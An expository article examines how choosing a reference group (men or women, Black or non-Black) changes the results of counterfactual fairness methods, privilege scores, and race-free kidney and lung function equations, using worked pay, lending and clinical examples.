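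In the pay example, this definition compares each woman's pay with what she would earn if the employer treated her as a man with her experience, and each man's pay with what he would earn as a woman with his. Paying everyone 3 per year of experience passes, and so does paying everyone 2. Paying nothing for experience, which leaves no gap, and paying 10 per year, which leaves a gap of 40, also pass. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions do not in general yield a unique policy. Because each person's own group is the baseline, the test doesn't need a reference value, but the employer still needs one to choose a rate.

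### Measuring the effect in both directions

An employer or a court may want to know how much of an existing gap is unfair before anyone changes the pay scheme. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, split the total effect of A into a direct and an indirect part. The indirect effect holds A fixed on the direct route and changes only the mediator. The two parts have to run in opposite directions for the sum to work:

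$$\text{total}_{a'\to a} = \text{direct}_{a'\to a} - \text{indirect}_{a\to a'}$$

In the pay example, this becomes −18 = −10 − 8 for the change from male to female. The 8 is how much women's average pay would rise, from 32 to 40, if they had men's experience and kept their own rates. Reversing the direction of both parts splits the same 18 into 6 and 12.

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) applies the same formula to the Adult data. Women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the paper attributes about 16 of those points to the direct effect. The reverse split would give a different figure if, for instance, education or working hours raised men's incomes more than women's.

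Plečko and Bareinboim note that the split "is not unique" and propose averaging the two versions, so nobody has to pick a direction. In the pay example, averaging gives a direct effect of 8 and an indirect effect of 10. They applied the measure to 2018 census data on US government employees, among whom men earned $14,000 a year more than women on average. They estimated a direct effect of $9,980 and an indirect effect, through family status, education and work, of $5,126.

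The average is a reasonable summary, but it can hide a direct effect. Suppose the employer pays men 20 plus 3 per year of experience and women 28 plus 2 per year of experience. At 10 years, women earn 2 less than men, and at 6 years they earn 2 more. The averaged direct effect is zero, although almost no man earns the same as a woman with equal experience. Plečko and Bareinboim's method for training a fair predictor avoids this because it sets the effect to zero in each direction separately.

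#### Whose circumstances count

An analyst who averages the directions still has to choose which people to average over. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) includes this group in the definition of each effect, separately from the baseline value of A.

In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a startup prefers men among its younger applicants and women among its older ones, by 20 percentage points in each case. The average direct effect over all applicants is zero. But the female applicants tend to be younger, so being female reduces their chance of a job by 3.6 points on average. The model is symmetric between men and women, so being male reduces the male applicants' chance by the same amount. Whether the startup discriminates on average against women, against men, or against neither therefore depends on which applicants the analyst averages over.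 Plečko and Bareinboim's averaged measure still requires this choice, and they calculated the measure for women in the census data.

Plečko and Bareinboim also need a reference group when they correct data instead of measuring bias. Their algorithm maps one group's values onto the other's, except for variables that the organisation may lawfully use out of business necessity. If experience is such a variable and the algorithm maps women onto men, a woman with 6 years of experience keeps that experience and receives a man's pay, which leaves the gap of 12. Mapping men onto women leaves the gap of 8. They prove that the averaged direct effect is zero after either mapping.

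### The closest fair world

Nabi and Shpitser look for the distribution closest to the observed one in which the unfair path-specific effect is zero or lies within a narrow band around zero. They describe this distribution as a hypothetical "fair world". Its distance from the observed distribution p is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

where z runs over all possible records. It is zero if q equals p and grows as q makes the actual data less likely. In practice, Nabi and Shpitser fit a model by maximum likelihood, the usual method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, and add the limit on the unfair effect as a constraint.

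They tested this on records of Florida defendants, treating the direct effect of race on predicted reoffending as unfair and the effect through prior convictions as fair. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from White to Black along the direct route multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Constraining this ratio to lie between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out of the model reduced it to 64.0%. Constraining the unfair effect reduced accuracy more on the Adult data, from 82% to 72%.

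This method does not explicitly treat women as men or men as women, and both groups' predictions can change. Still, it avoids the choice of reference only in some cases. In a linear model without an interaction, for example, setting the direct effect to zero means setting the coefficient on A to zero, which is the same constraint whichever group is the reference.

When there is an interaction, the direction of the constrained effect matters, because the effect runs from a baseline a′ to a. The pay example shows how much it matters if we assume equal numbers of men and women, a standard deviation of 4 years for experience within each sex, and normally distributed pay with the same spread around each formula. Under these assumptions, if only the two straight-line pay formulas can change, the closest fair world is the one with the smallest average squared change in pay.

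| Direct effect set to zero | Men's pay | Women's pay | Averages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male to female | 16.7 + 3M | 18.3 + 2.83M | 46.7 and 35.3 | 11.3 |
| Female to male | 13 + 3.5M | 22 + 2M | 48 and 34 | 14 |

Each constraint requires the two formulas to agree only at the baseline group's average experience, which is 10 years in the first row and 6 in the second. In the second row, a woman with 10 years of experience earns 42 and a man with 10 years earns 48, even though the natural direct effect from female to male is zero. The remaining gap of 14 is also larger than the gap at either group's actual rates.

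A modeller can avoid choosing a direction by constraining both effects at once. The men's and women's formulas must then agree at 6 years and at 10 years, and since both are straight lines, they must be the same formula. The closest single formula is 17.8 + 2.9M, which leaves a gap of 11.6. But choosing the closest formula favours the larger group, as changing the bank's data as little as possible did. If 90% of employees were men, the closest formula would leave a gap of 12.1, and if 10% were men, it would leave a gap of 9.2.

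#### Later versions

*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) extends the method to sequences of decisions. Its motivating example is a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide which families to investigate. The paper constrains the effect of race on each decision and on the final outcome, and it still defines each effect by a change in race from a baseline value to another value.

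Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, show that which fair world is closest to the real one also depends on which parts of the distribution may change. The original method kept the observed distribution of background features such as age. They prove that letting more of the distribution change gives a fair world at least as close to the real one, and usually closer, since there are more ways to satisfy the constraint. This helps prediction but is harder to justify as an account of fairness, because the extra closeness may come from changing features that nobody had objected to. For example, an employer could reduce the measured direct effect by imagining a workforce with different experience, without changing how it pays anyone.

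### Side effects on the acceptable routes

In *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object more generally that a constraint on the unfair effect can also alter parts of the model that were acceptable, and that there may be several ways of altering them.

Tang and colleagues use a linear model with the same structure as one from Chiappa and Gillam. The direct effect of A on the outcome is unfair, and so is its effect through M. M also influences another variable, L. They first apply constraints that Kilbertus and colleagues proposed, one of which requires M's direct effect on the outcome to cancel its effect through L. The constrained fit has no unique solution, and they present two sets of coefficients that satisfy the constraints. They obtain a third set by removing the effects of A on M and on the outcome, which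 is enough to satisfy Nabi and Shpitser's constraint.

The three fits give different coefficients even for links that were never in dispute. One example is the link to the outcome from C, a background variable that A does not affect. Its coefficient moved away from the true value by a different amount in each fit, and Tang and colleagues see "no obvious reason" to prefer any of these values. Their model has no interaction between A and the other variables, so these differences do not come from the direction of comparison and are a further source of arbitrariness.

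Even a constraint with a unique solution can distort the effect along an acceptable route. Suppose the employer pays men 20 plus 3 per year of experience and women 14 plus 3 per year, with the same assumptions about numbers and spread as before. The best single formula without sex is 14.6 + 3.3M. Each year of experience now adds 3.3 instead of 3 because men have more experience, so it partly stands in for being a man. The predicted gap in average pay between men and women is 13.2, but the difference in experience accounts for only 12 at the rate the employer pays both sexes. The other 1.2 comes from the discrimination, which the formula partly attributes to experience.

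Tang and colleagues consider fitting the model without any constraint and then deleting the terms for the unfair links, which leaves the coefficients on the acceptable links unchanged. They reject this as a general method because many models, such as neural networks, have no separate terms to delete.

The remedy also has a hidden reference value, because deleting every term that includes A gives the same result as setting A to 0. In the original pay example, with men coded as 0, the pay formula is 20 + 3M − AM, and deletion applies men's rates to everyone and leaves a gap of 12. With women coded as 0, the same data give 20 + 2M + AM, and deletion applies women's rates to everyone and leaves a gap of 8. An analyst who coded the sexes without much thought would choose between these gaps without noticing. Tang and colleagues make the choice explicit in their own method, which sets the inputs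 of unfair links to reference points that most benefit the least advantaged.

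## How predictions and decisions move when the reference changes

When a bank removes the whole effect of sex, switching the reference value changes each applicant's fair target by the gap between men and women at that applicant's rank. To derive this, let $q_a(u)$ be the score at rank u in group a. At the bank, $q_{\text{male}}(u) = 40 + 40u$ and $q_{\text{female}}(u) = 30 + 40u$. Under reference a, every applicant of rank u receives the target $q_a(u)$, whatever their sex. Switching from a to a′ therefore changes the target by

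$$q_{a'}(u) - q_a(u)$$

At the bank, this difference is 10 points at every rank, so switching from the male to the female reference lowers everyone's target by 10 points.

A person's score differs from that of their counterpart in the other group by the same amount. The woman who scores 58 has a male counterpart who scores 68, so everyone at her rank, man or woman, gains 10 points when the bank switches from the female to the male reference.

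The average change over all ranks equals the difference between the two groups' average scores, which are 60 and 50 at the bank. If rank is independent of sex, the average change is 10 points whether women make up 3% or 90% of applicants.

The gap can also vary with rank. Suppose women scored 50 + 20u instead of 30 + 40u, so that both sexes averaged 60. Switching from the male to the female reference would leave the average target unchanged, but it would raise the target for everyone below the median and lower it for everyone above. An applicant of rank 0.1 would go from 44 to 52, and one of rank 0.9 from 76 to 68. With a cut-off of 55, the bank would approve 62.5% of applicants under the male reference and 75% under the female one. With a cut-off of 65, it would approve 37.5% and 25%, respectively. So a lender that finds no gap in average scores may still have to choose a reference, and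 neither reference need approve more applicants at every cut-off.

### Fixed cut-offs and fixed places

The effect of changing the reference depends on how the bank turns scores into decisions. If it approves everyone who reaches a fixed cut-off, the approval rate under reference a is the share of group a that reaches the cut-off now. In the original example, with a cut-off of 60, the rate is 50% under the male reference and 25% under the female one. The group-weighted target, 37 + 40u, reaches 60 at a rank of 0.575, so the bank approves 42.5% of applicants. The table gives the numbers for 1,400 men and 600 women.

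| Scores used | Men approved | Women approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scores | 700 | 150 | 850 |
| Male reference | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Female reference | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Group-weighted average | 595 | 255 | 850 |

With the male reference, 150 more women get loans and no man loses one. With the female reference, 350 men lose loans and no woman gains one. The group-weighted average moves 105 loans from men to women. The total stays at 850 only because both sexes' scores are spread evenly over ranges of the same width, and with other distributions it would usually change a little. Medical formulas that include race are also used with fixed cut-offs, so changing their reference group can move patients across a treatment threshold.

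Now suppose the bank has money for exactly 850 loans and gives them to the applicants with the highest fair scores. Under every reference, the loans go to the same 595 men and 255 women, who are the applicants with ranks of 0.575 or more. Only the lowest score that gets a loan changes, from 63 under the male reference to 60 under the average and 53 under the female one. Likewise, if a university fills a fixed number of seats by fair score, changing the reference doesn't change who gets in.

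*Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2020) presents a method for selecting a fixed number of candidates, k, when there are several protected attributes. It recomputes every candidate's score as though they all belonged to one subgroup, such as Black women, and then takes the k highest. The paper uses the unprivileged subgroup as the reference. With a fixed cut-off, this choice would usually let the fewest candidates through. In the paper's main model, however, it doesn't affect who is selected, because race and gender add a fixed amount to each subgroup's scores, so a different reference would change every candidate's score by the same constant.

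Yang and colleagues ranked 4,162 people with arrest records from lowest to highest risk score, to decide whom to release or support first. When they removed the effects of race and gender on both prior arrests and the risk score, the first 500 people were all Black, although 31% of the people in the data were White. Changing the reference group would not have altered this result. Their model preserves each person's distance from their predicted score rather than their rank. A Black defendant with the lowest possible score is further below their predicted score than a White defendant with the same score, which probably explains why the first 500 were all Black.

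An evaluation that uses only the order of the scores will miss the main effect of changing the reference. *FairPOT* (2025) describes a method that moves one group's scores towards the other's, and reports that reversing the direction made a negligible difference on four datasets. The test measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and measured fairness by comparing similar chances across groups. Adding 10 points to every score would not change any of these chances. The result is good evidence that the order barely changed, but the test could not have detected a change in how many people reach a cut-off.

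### When the order changes

If a score depends on a single latent rank $u$ and rises with it in both groups, the order of applicants is the same under either reference. An applicant with a higher $u$ has a higher $q_a(u)$ whichever group $a$ is, even if the gap between the groups varies with rank.

This argument fails when the score depends on two latent ranks and the groups' scores weight them differently. Suppose that u₁ is an applicant's rank for income and u₂ their rank for credit history, and that

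$$\text{men's score} = 40 + 30u_1 + 10u_2$$

$$\text{women's score} = 30 + 10u_1 + 30u_2$$

Men still average 60 and women 50. Applicant P has ranks of 0.9 and 0.2, and applicant Q has ranks of 0.2 and 0.9.

| Reference | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 69 | 55 |
| Female | 45 | 59 |

P ranks above Q under the male reference and below Q under the female one. Sex has no effect on either person's score under either reference. If the bank has one loan left, the choice of reference determines which of them gets it.

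Reversals like the one between P and Q are common. If the two ranks are independent, switching the reference reverses the order of about 30% of randomly chosen pairs of applicants. If the bank can lend to half of its applicants, a third of those who get loans under the male reference don't get them under the female one. One applicant in eight scores higher under the female reference, although women's average score is 10 points lower. This is because switching from male to female changes an applicant's score by −10 − 20u₁ + 20u₂, which is positive when u₂ exceeds u₁ by more than 0.5.

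People keep the same order under both references only when one set of fair targets is an increasing function of the other, most simply when the two differ by a constant. Yang and colleagues' main model has this property, but the model they fitted to health-care data does not. There, the use of medical care varies with age along a separate curve for each of four subgroups defined by race and gender. The method keeps each patient's age fixed when it recomputes their score, so using another subgroup's curve could reverse the order of a younger and an older patient.

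In such cases the choice of reference also determines which characteristics matter most. The bank mainly rewards income under the male reference and credit history under the female reference. The fact that the bank approves more people under the male reference does not by itself justify weighting income three times as heavily as credit history.

### Simulations in both directions

The extent of these effects in practice depends on the data and on how well a method estimates the ranks. Bothmann and colleagues ran their simulated comparison of warping and fairadapt in both directions. Each of the 1,000 runs had 10,000 training records and 1,000 test records, and about 31% of the applicants were women, as in the German credit records.

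The table shows what remained of the original gap of 11.2 percentage points between men's and women's predicted chances of being a good risk, and how well each method reproduced the true fair world.

| | Warping, male reference | Warping, female reference | fairadapt, male reference | fairadapt, female reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, men minus women (points) | −0.16 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
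| Range of the gap in 95% of runs | −1.5 to 1.2 | −1.0 to 2.6 | −2.7 to 2.9 | −2.6 to 2.9 |
| Runs in which savings differed detectably from the fair world | 0.4% | 0.3% | 27.6% | 26.5% |
| Runs in which credit risk differed detectably from the fair world | 0% | 0% | 17.9% | 12.4% |
| Group fairness checks passed, out of 5 | 4.70 | 2.53 | 4.27 | 4.28 |

Both methods removed nearly all of the average gap in both directions. They also ranked people similarly whichever reference they used, with an average correlation between the two directions of 0.96 for warping and 0.98 for fairadapt. Some decisions could still depend on the reference. If the two sets of scores were jointly normal and half of the applicants won, about 9% of the winners under one reference would lose under the other at a correlation of 0.96, and about 6% at 0.98.

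Bothmann and colleagues plot the level shift between the two directions but don't state its size. It is about 11 points, according to the derivation at the start of this section. Age has the same distribution for both sexes in the simulation, so the average change should equal the recorded gap between men and women.

#### The group fairness checks

Bothmann and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference group has "no relevant impact on the performance" of either method, and attribute the differences they found to the smaller number of women. The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. It shows how many of five statistics were, on average, within about 5% of each other for women and men: accuracy, the share of predictions that were positive, the share of positive predictions that were correct, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The average was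 4.70 for warping with men as the reference, 2.53 for warping with women as the reference, and 1.44 for the recorded data.

The largest change was in the false positive rate, the share of bad risks whom the model labels good. With the male reference, women's rate was 0.98 times men's. With the female reference, it was 1.44 times men's, although the model labelled almost equal shares of the two sexes as good risks. Warping did better even when Bothmann and colleagues deliberately omitted an arrow from its causal graph. With that graph and the male reference, it passed 4.00 checks.

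The problem must lie in how warping approximated the female-reference world, not in the female reference itself. The true fair world passed 4.60 checks with men as the reference and 4.64 with women, and fairadapt did equally well in both directions.

Ordinary sampling error is an unlikely explanation, because the ratio of 1.44 is an average over 1,000 runs, and sampling error should largely cancel out over that many. The imbalance in group size could still have contributed indirectly. When men are mapped to women's values, warping alters 69% of the training records instead of 31%, so any systematic error in the altered records has more influence on the final model. Testing this would require warping in both directions on groups of equal size. Leininger and colleagues simulated equal groups but mapped only the disadvantaged group to the advantaged one.

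The warped data fail half of these checks, while the true fair world passes nearly all of them, which is a sign that the warped data do not resemble it. Bothmann and colleagues give the checks little weight. They call the results for the reversed direction somewhat inconclusive, and they argue that such group statistics don't express a clear idea of fairness and can neither prove nor disprove that warping works. That is a reasonable view of the statistics as definitions of fairness, but the comparison with the true fair world doesn't use them as definitions.

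Their conclusion is therefore sound for the average gap and for fairadapt, but too strong for warping. It also concerns only performance, or how closely a method reproduces the fair world for a given reference. Even if a method reproduced the male-reference and female-reference worlds perfectly, the bank would still have two sets of predictions 11 points apart.

### Why sample size favours the larger group

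Bothmann and colleagues recommend mapping the smaller group to the larger one, which makes the larger group the reference. In the simplest case, this choice gives no estimation advantage, even though a larger group's distribution is easier to estimate.

Suppose the bank estimates each sex's distribution by sorting its recorded scores. To move an applicant from group b to reference a, it has to estimate the applicant's rank in b and then the score at that rank in a. Both steps add error. With $n_a$ and $n_b$ records in the two groups, the variance of the new score is approximately

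$$\left(\frac{dq_a}{du}\right)^2 u(1-u)\left(\frac{1}{n_a}+\frac{1}{n_b}\right)$$

This formula is symmetric in the sizes of the two groups, so swapping them doesn't change the result. With 6,900 men and 3,100 women, the new score of an applicant at the median has a standard error of 0.43 points, whichever sex is the reference.

Making the larger group the reference confines estimation error to fewer records, because the bank only has to estimate scores for people outside the reference group. With men as the reference, it estimates scores for 31% of applicants and uses recorded scores for the rest. The estimated share rises to 69% when women are the reference.

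This is a good reason to prefer the larger group if the bank is indifferent between the two fair worlds, but otherwise a weak one, because the choice of reference moves every score by 10 points, while the error it helps to limit is less than half a point. With a hundred times as many records, the error would shrink to 0.04 points, and the scores under the two references would still differ by 10.

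The advice, like the aim of changing the data as little as possible, makes the larger group the reference regardless of how that group got its scores. In lending data the larger group is often the better-treated one, so the advice tends to raise the worse-treated group's scores. But 69% of the people in the arrest records that Yang and colleagues used are Black. There, the advice would make Black defendants the reference and raise White defendants' risk scores to match, even if discrimination had inflated Black defendants' scores.

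### Measuring who is disadvantaged

Bothmann and colleagues also use warping to find the people whom discrimination has hurt most, by comparing each person's prediction in the recorded data with their prediction in the fair world. They applied this to the German credit data, training on 800 records and testing on 200, with men as the only reference. Under warping, every woman's prediction improved, young women's most of all, while men's hardly changed on average. Savings changed the most of any variable, which they take as a sign that it carries the strongest effect of sex.

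This pattern depends partly on the choice of reference. If women were the reference, their features would stay the same and men's would change, so the largest differences would appear among men.

In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025) turn the comparison into a general measure, a person's prediction in the real world minus their prediction in a fair world. A negative score indicates a disadvantage. They call the concept "agnostic to the precise definition of the fair world". In their simulation, the fair world gives everyone the male value of the attribute. The scores at the imaginary bank show how much the measure depends on which fair world is chosen.

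| Reference | Each man's score | Each woman's score |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0 | −10 |
| Female | +10 | 0 |
| Group-weighted average | +3 | −7 |

The difference between a man's score and a woman's is 10 in every row. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) derives a similar result for hiring software with a linear scoring formula. It measures the bias in each decision as $\sum_j w_j(x_j - \beta_j)$, where $x_j$ are the candidate's protected features, $w_j$ are their weights in the score and $\beta_j$ are baseline values from the privileged group. Subtracting one group's average bias from the other's cancels the baseline. The result also holds for privilege scores when the formula is not linear, because the fair-world prediction has the same average in both groups and also cancels.

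The individual scores are less robust. Suppose women at the bank scored 30 + 30u, so that the gap grew with rank. With men as the reference, a woman of rank 0.1 would have a privilege score of −11 and a woman of rank 0.9 a score of −19, showing that the higher-ranked woman had lost more. With women as the reference, both would score 0. The scores would still show which men had gained most, but not which women had lost most, which is one of the measure's main purposes.

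#### Privilege scores in mortgage data

Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues calculated privilege scores for US mortgage applications from 2022, mapping the records of non-White applicants to the values of White applicants. In all three places studied, the average score for non-White applicants was close to the raw gap in approval rates.

| | Approval rate, White | Approval rate, non-White | Gap (points) | Average privilege score, non-White (points) |
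|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 70.7% | 46.7% | 24.0 | −24.9 |
| Wisconsin | 83.7% | 73.4% | 10.3 | −10.2 |
| New York County | 83.2% | 79.5% | 3.7 | −3.9 |

This match follows from the derivation of the level shift. If rank is independent of race, moving a group to the reference distribution changes its average by the difference between the two groups' averages. With non-White applicants as the reference, the average privilege score in Louisiana should be close to zero for non-White applicants and about +24 for White applicants. Average privilege scores therefore add little to the recorded approval rates. The additional information is in individuals' scores and in how much each feature contributes to them.

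Each score includes a part that is the same for everyone, which Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues call the global intercept. It is the average prediction of the model trained on real data minus that of the model trained on fair-world data, both computed on the same real-world features. In Louisiana it was −8.2 points, a third of the average score for non-White applicants. White applicants' scores include it too, although other components can offset it. With non-White applicants as the reference, the fair-world data would contain fewer approvals, so the global intercept should become positive.

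#### Appeals and audits

Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues suggest that people could use their privilege scores to challenge decisions. In a fictional example, a bank rejects a woman called Amina because it predicts only a 30% chance that she will repay a mortgage. Without gender discrimination the prediction would be 97%, so her score is −0.67, and she cites it in her appeal. Her case is strong if men are the reference. If women are the reference, her features stay the same and her prediction changes only because the bank retrains the model on men's altered records. Her score might then be close to zero, and the bank could reply that it would have treated her the same way in a fair world.

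Another example is a law that requires the scores of protected groups to centre on zero. A regulator finds that the scores of Black women do not, and refuses to approve the bank's system. If the law didn't name a reference, the bank could recalculate the scores with Black women as the reference and pass the test without changing any decisions. A law that required equal average scores across groups would close this loophole, since the difference between group averages is the same under every reference. But it would amount to requiring equal average predictions, which a regulator can check without constructing a fair world.

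## Removing race from kidney and lung formulas

For years, American laboratories reported different kidney and lung results for Black patients than for other patients with the same test values, because the formulas they used included race. Medical societies now recommend formulas without it. These are ordinary regression formulas, not counterfactual fairness methods, and they don't estimate what a patient's results would have been had the patient been of another race. But there are several ways to make a formula treat two groups alike, so its designers faced the same choice of reference value as the bank.

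### Kidney function

The usual measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly requires infusing a substance and tracking how fast the patient clears it, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

In the studies behind the formulas, Black participants had more creatinine on average than non-Black participants with the same measured GFR. The 2009 equation from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) corrected for this by multiplying Black patients' estimates by 1.159. For a man whose creatinine level s is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it was

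$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times (s/0.9)^{-1.209} \times 0.9929^{\text{age}} \times 1.159^{A}$$

where A is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else.

Some hospitals dropped the race factor from the equation, which gives everyone the non-Black value. CKD-EPI also refitted the equation to the same data without race, and the result became the 2021 equation. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.5, the 2009 equation gives an estimated GFR of 62 if he is Black and 53 if he is not. Dropping the factor gives 53 for both, and the refitted equation gives 56.

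An estimate below 60 counts as a sign of chronic kidney disease, and the estimate for a Black man with these values drops below 60 under either option. The refit moves some other people above 60, such as a non-Black man of the same age with a creatinine level of 1.4, whose estimate rises from 58 to 61.

Both options replace A with a fixed number c, as in the bank's formula. Dropping the factor sets c to 0. The refit behaves roughly as if c were a little over a third, close to the 31.5% of participants in the original data who were Black. A regression without race gives estimates between those for the two groups, and how close they are to each depends on how many people from each group the researchers recruited.

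#### Checking the options against measured function

Kidney estimates, unlike the bank's scores, can be compared with a true value. CKD-EPI tested the equations on 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured, 579 of them Black, and projected how many American adults would have chronic kidney disease under each equation. The table gives median errors in millilitres per minute.

| Equation | Error, Black patients | Error, non-Black patients | Black adults with the disease | Non-Black adults with the disease |
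|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 4.56 million | 25.17 million |
| 2009, non-Black value for everyone | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 5.65 million | 25.17 million |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 5.18 million | 22.02 million |

The difference between the two groups' errors is 7.6 under both race-free options. Giving everyone the non-Black value puts nearly all of the error on Black patients, while the refit divides it about equally. CKD-EPI also varied the weight of Black participants in the data from 0 to 100%, which changed the error within each group but not the difference between the groups. Moving the reference shifted everyone's estimate in the same direction, as in the bank example.

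Compared with the 2009 equation, using the non-Black value for everyone adds about 1.1 million diagnoses of kidney disease, all among Black people. The refit adds about 0.6 million diagnoses among Black adults and removes about 3.2 million among non-Black adults.

The gap of 7.6 arises because creatinine reflects race as well as kidney function, just as a red car in Kusner and colleagues' example reflects race as well as aggressive driving. A formula that ignores race therefore gives Black patients lower estimates than non-Black patients whose kidneys work equally well.

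Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, defends the old equation on these grounds, arguing that it led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. That was only roughly true in CKD-EPI's test, where the old equation overestimated Black patients' function by 3.2 more than other patients', though this gap was less than half the new equation's. The old equation also applied one factor to everyone classed as Black, however much they differed. Williams cites a higher projection, 5.51 million, for the number of non-Black adults who would lose a diagnosis.

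#### Why the United States chose the refit

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the use of race. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, it judged each option on six points:

- whether laboratories had standardised tests available
- how easily they could adopt the equation
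- how diverse the people in the underlying data were
- how well the estimates matched measured GFR
- the consequences for care, research and the tracking of disease
- how well the approach served patients

After ten months, the task force recommended that every American laboratory adopt the refitted equation immediately, based mainly on CKD-EPI's results. CKD-EPI had warned that the non-Black value could produce large errors for some Black patients, and suggested that the refit might be more equitable because it averages the observed differences over everyone. Four of the researchers who developed the refit also sat on the task force.

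Later evidence supports the warning. In one study included in the meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, the non-Black value underestimated Black patients' GFR by an average of 12.3.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that the refit is fairer, though. It reduces one group's error by increasing the other's, and the balance between the two depends on who took part in the studies. Black people make up about 13% of American adults, well below their share of the data. Weighting the data to match the population would have moved the equation towards the non-Black value, leaving Black patients with more of the error.

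The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports using the 2009 equation with the non-Black value for everyone, because Black people are a smaller part of Europe's population, according to *CYSTATIN C*, an article on kidney disease in people with diabetes. This approach is accurate for most European patients but least accurate for Black patients.

#### A better measurement shrinks the problem

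Cystatin C, another substance in the blood, depends much less on race. CKD-EPI's equation based on cystatin C alone has never included race, and its median error was an overestimate of 0.1 for Black patients and an underestimate of 0.7 for others. Because this gap is so small, the choice of reference group makes little difference.

Cystatin C alone is no more precise for individual patients than creatinine. Using both substances without race gave better estimates, which were 0.1 too low for Black patients and 2.9 too high for others, and more than 90% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value. Wider testing for cystatin C would therefore improve accuracy more than further argument about which creatinine equation to use, although it wouldn't completely remove the gap between the groups.

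### Lung function

Spirometry measures how much air a person can breathe out. The two main readings are the volume in the first second (FEV1) and the total volume (FVC). Doctors compare each reading with the value predicted for healthy non-smokers of the same age, sex and height, and often express it as a percentage of that prediction. The percentage therefore depends on which healthy non-smokers were measured to make the prediction.

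The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international project, published separate equations for four groups in 2012. Its newer GLI Global equations give the same prediction regardless of group. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements*, the 2023 paper that introduced them, used the original data but weighted each record by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that each group contributes a quarter of the total weight. The table uses GLI's names for the groups, and the last column is calculated from the group sizes.

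| Group | People | Share of records | Weight per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 57,395 | 77.4% | 1.0 |
| South East Asian | 8,255 | 11.1% | 7.0 |
| North East Asian | 4,992 | 6.7% | 11.5 |
| African American | 3,545 | 4.8% | 16.2 |

Equal weights prevent the largest group from dominating, but the result depends on how GLI defined the groups. The two Asian groups together get half of the weight. If GLI had combined them, each of the three resulting groups would have had a third, and the predictions would have been different. All the data for the African American group come from Black people in the United States. *Implications of reference equations for interpretation of spirometry in three African countries* (Banze, Calderwood and colleagues, 2025) points out that the only records from Africa come from 1,143 people in Algeria and Tunisia, whom GLI classed as Caucasian.

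#### What counts as normal

Measured GFR can settle which kidney prediction is right, but no measurement can do the same for lungs. A spirometer can correctly record the volume of air without showing whether that volume is normal. If pollution, poverty and other harmful exposures caused the whole gap between Black and White people's readings, a separate norm for Black people would hide damage to their lungs, but if exposures caused none of it, a shared norm would label healthy people as impaired.

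Using GLI Global amounts to assuming that exposures cause 62% of the gap in FEV1 between Black and White people. The 62% comes from giving four groups equal weight, so it isn't evidence about the effect of exposures.

An older explanation for the gap in lung function between racial groups was that their chest sizes differ at the same height. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* tested this on 6,984 people by adding sitting height to the equations. Predictions became slightly more precise, but the differences between groups remained. This weakens the case that body shape explains the gap, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to exposures.

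Banze and colleagues tested 806 people in Mozambique, Tanzania and Zimbabwe who had no known lung disease and little or no history of smoking. The share classed as having impaired lungs depended heavily on the reference equation. It was 15% under GLI's African American equation, 26% under GLI Global and 49% under the Caucasian equation.

The African American equation fitted these people best of the GLI equations, but that doesn't make it the right standard of health. All the participants lived with someone who had tuberculosis, and 92% of the households lived on less than $1.90 per person per day. Deprivation may have reduced their lung function, and an equation that fits them well would then count that loss as normal. Banze and colleagues accept that no equation can be free of such influences. They also worry about overdiagnosis in countries with little capacity to treat lung disease.

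GLI's 2012 equations also included an "Other" category, which, according to *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry*, averaged the four groups' predictions. It classed 33% of the same people as impaired, more than GLI Global did, although both weight the groups equally. This is probably because GLI Global pools the people instead of averaging the predictions. A pooled population is more varied, so its range of normal values is wider and fewer people fall below it.

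#### Who would be reclassified

Replacing the 2012 equations with GLI Global raises the predicted values for Black patients and lowers them for White patients, so the same reading looks worse than before for a Black patient and better for a White one. Projections from a national health survey suggest that the change could reclassify breathing impairment for 12.5 million Americans, medical impairment ratings for 8.16 million, firefighting eligibility for 2.28 million and the severity of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) for 2.05 million. Disability payments could change for 413,000 veterans.

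| Projected net change | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| People with non-obstructive impairment (low volume without blocked airflow) | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| People with moderate or severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
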